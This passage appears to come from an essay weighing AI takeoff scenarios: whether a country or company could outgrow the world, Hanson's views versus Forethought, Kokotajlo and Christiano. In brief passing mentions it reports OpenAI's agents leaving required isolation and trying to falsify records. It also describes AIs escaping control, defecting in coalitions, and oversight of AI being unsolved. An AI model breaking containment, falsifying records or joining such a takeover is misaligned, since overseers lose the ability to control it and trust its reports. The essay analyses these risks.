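No country makes everything it needs, and the supply chain for computer chips runs through many countries. But if cutting off trade temporarily reduced every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to cut off trade to get deals that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

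Forethought takes copying more seriously. Even if the best AI were American, most of the world's factories and workers would be elsewhere. American AI might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and if several AI companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit. The robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were eager to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, but leaves open whether it would make that effort.

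In a comment on that analysis, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that leaks will mostly stop once AIs have replaced human researchers, because no human will know the secrets. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, might then outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This assumes that the AIs themselves keep secrets and stay where their owners put them. OpenAI's agents were required to stay isolated from one another and off the internet during their test, but they did neither.

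A single company would find it much harder. Forethought estimates that it would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Then, before a rival caught up, it would need to build up more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion worth. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month. Forethought expects capital to double about once a year soon after AI matches human ability, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. Capital might double faster if a software explosion came first, according to a later note. This is the economic route closest to Hanson's scenario, and it begins with a company that already has a monopoly.

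The analysis leaves out military intervention, which is a large omission because the countries falling behind would have years to see what was happening. They might eventually lose their chance to respond, though. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could make its lead permanent.

### A general explosion with nobody in front

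If rivals copy so quickly that none of this happens, every developer speeds up together. Chan and colleagues think the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power. But it would not slow the explosion, and it would give more people dangerous capabilities.

The main example is biological, and it doesn't require any developer to be ahead of the others. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each person. If the ability to design viruses arrived before the safeguards against misuse, the defence would be late as well as slow.

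Hanson replies that earlier revolutions in growth lifted large parts of the world together, and that the next transition should take about a decade. In a 2023 post quoted in *While I’ve written on this many times before*, he calls this plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal AI systems with the wrong goals. Testing may well reveal them, but society also has to agree on a response. He also thinks the economy may double every few months after the transition. At three months per doubling, output would grow more than 65,000-fold between two elections held four years apart, compared with about 20% at today's pace. Hanson relies on courts, regulators and elections to restrain AI, but under his own forecast they would have to handle thousands of times as much change in a single term.

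In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he answers that this is a fear of change in general, and that people who hold it should try to slow all change instead of concentrating on AI. Big changes have other causes too, but if AI speeds up everything else, anyone who wants to slow change in general should start with AI.

The other danger is that many AI systems escape control at once. Kokotajlo came to take this more seriously than the victory of a single project. In a reply to a reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he described powerful AI systems deciding it is time to defect, forming a coalition and overthrowing the existing order, much as human revolutionaries would.

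Hanson considers it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system. He expects them to compete, with people using some AIs as advisers against others. The Hugging Face attack shows that many AI agents can organise themselves without being asked. But those agents all came from one company, so the attack is weak evidence about what rival companies' systems would do.

AI systems might fail together without any agreement between them. Suppose that each of five developers' systems has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping control in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five escape in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If the developers train their systems in similar ways and the danger comes from a flaw they all share, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Hanson's taxi firm can replace its scheduling AI, but that doesn't help if every AI on the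 market has the same flaw.

Hanson also told AI Impacts that research on *agency problems*, in which someone hired to do a job serves their own interests instead, doesn't show that the problem gets worse when the agent is smarter. He was responding to an article by Christiano, who replied that he hadn't been describing an agency problem. Employers can usually inspect the work, stop paying or go to court. A smarter agent is more dangerous if it can get around those safeguards, for example by falsifying records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

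Hanson has suggested that if AIs can keep the peace among themselves, people could use the friendlier ones to help control the rest. People would first need a reliable way to tell which ones are friendly. Chan and colleagues report that the problem of using AI systems to reliably oversee other AI systems is still unsolved, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Solving this problem is a large part of the safety work that Hanson wanted to postpone.
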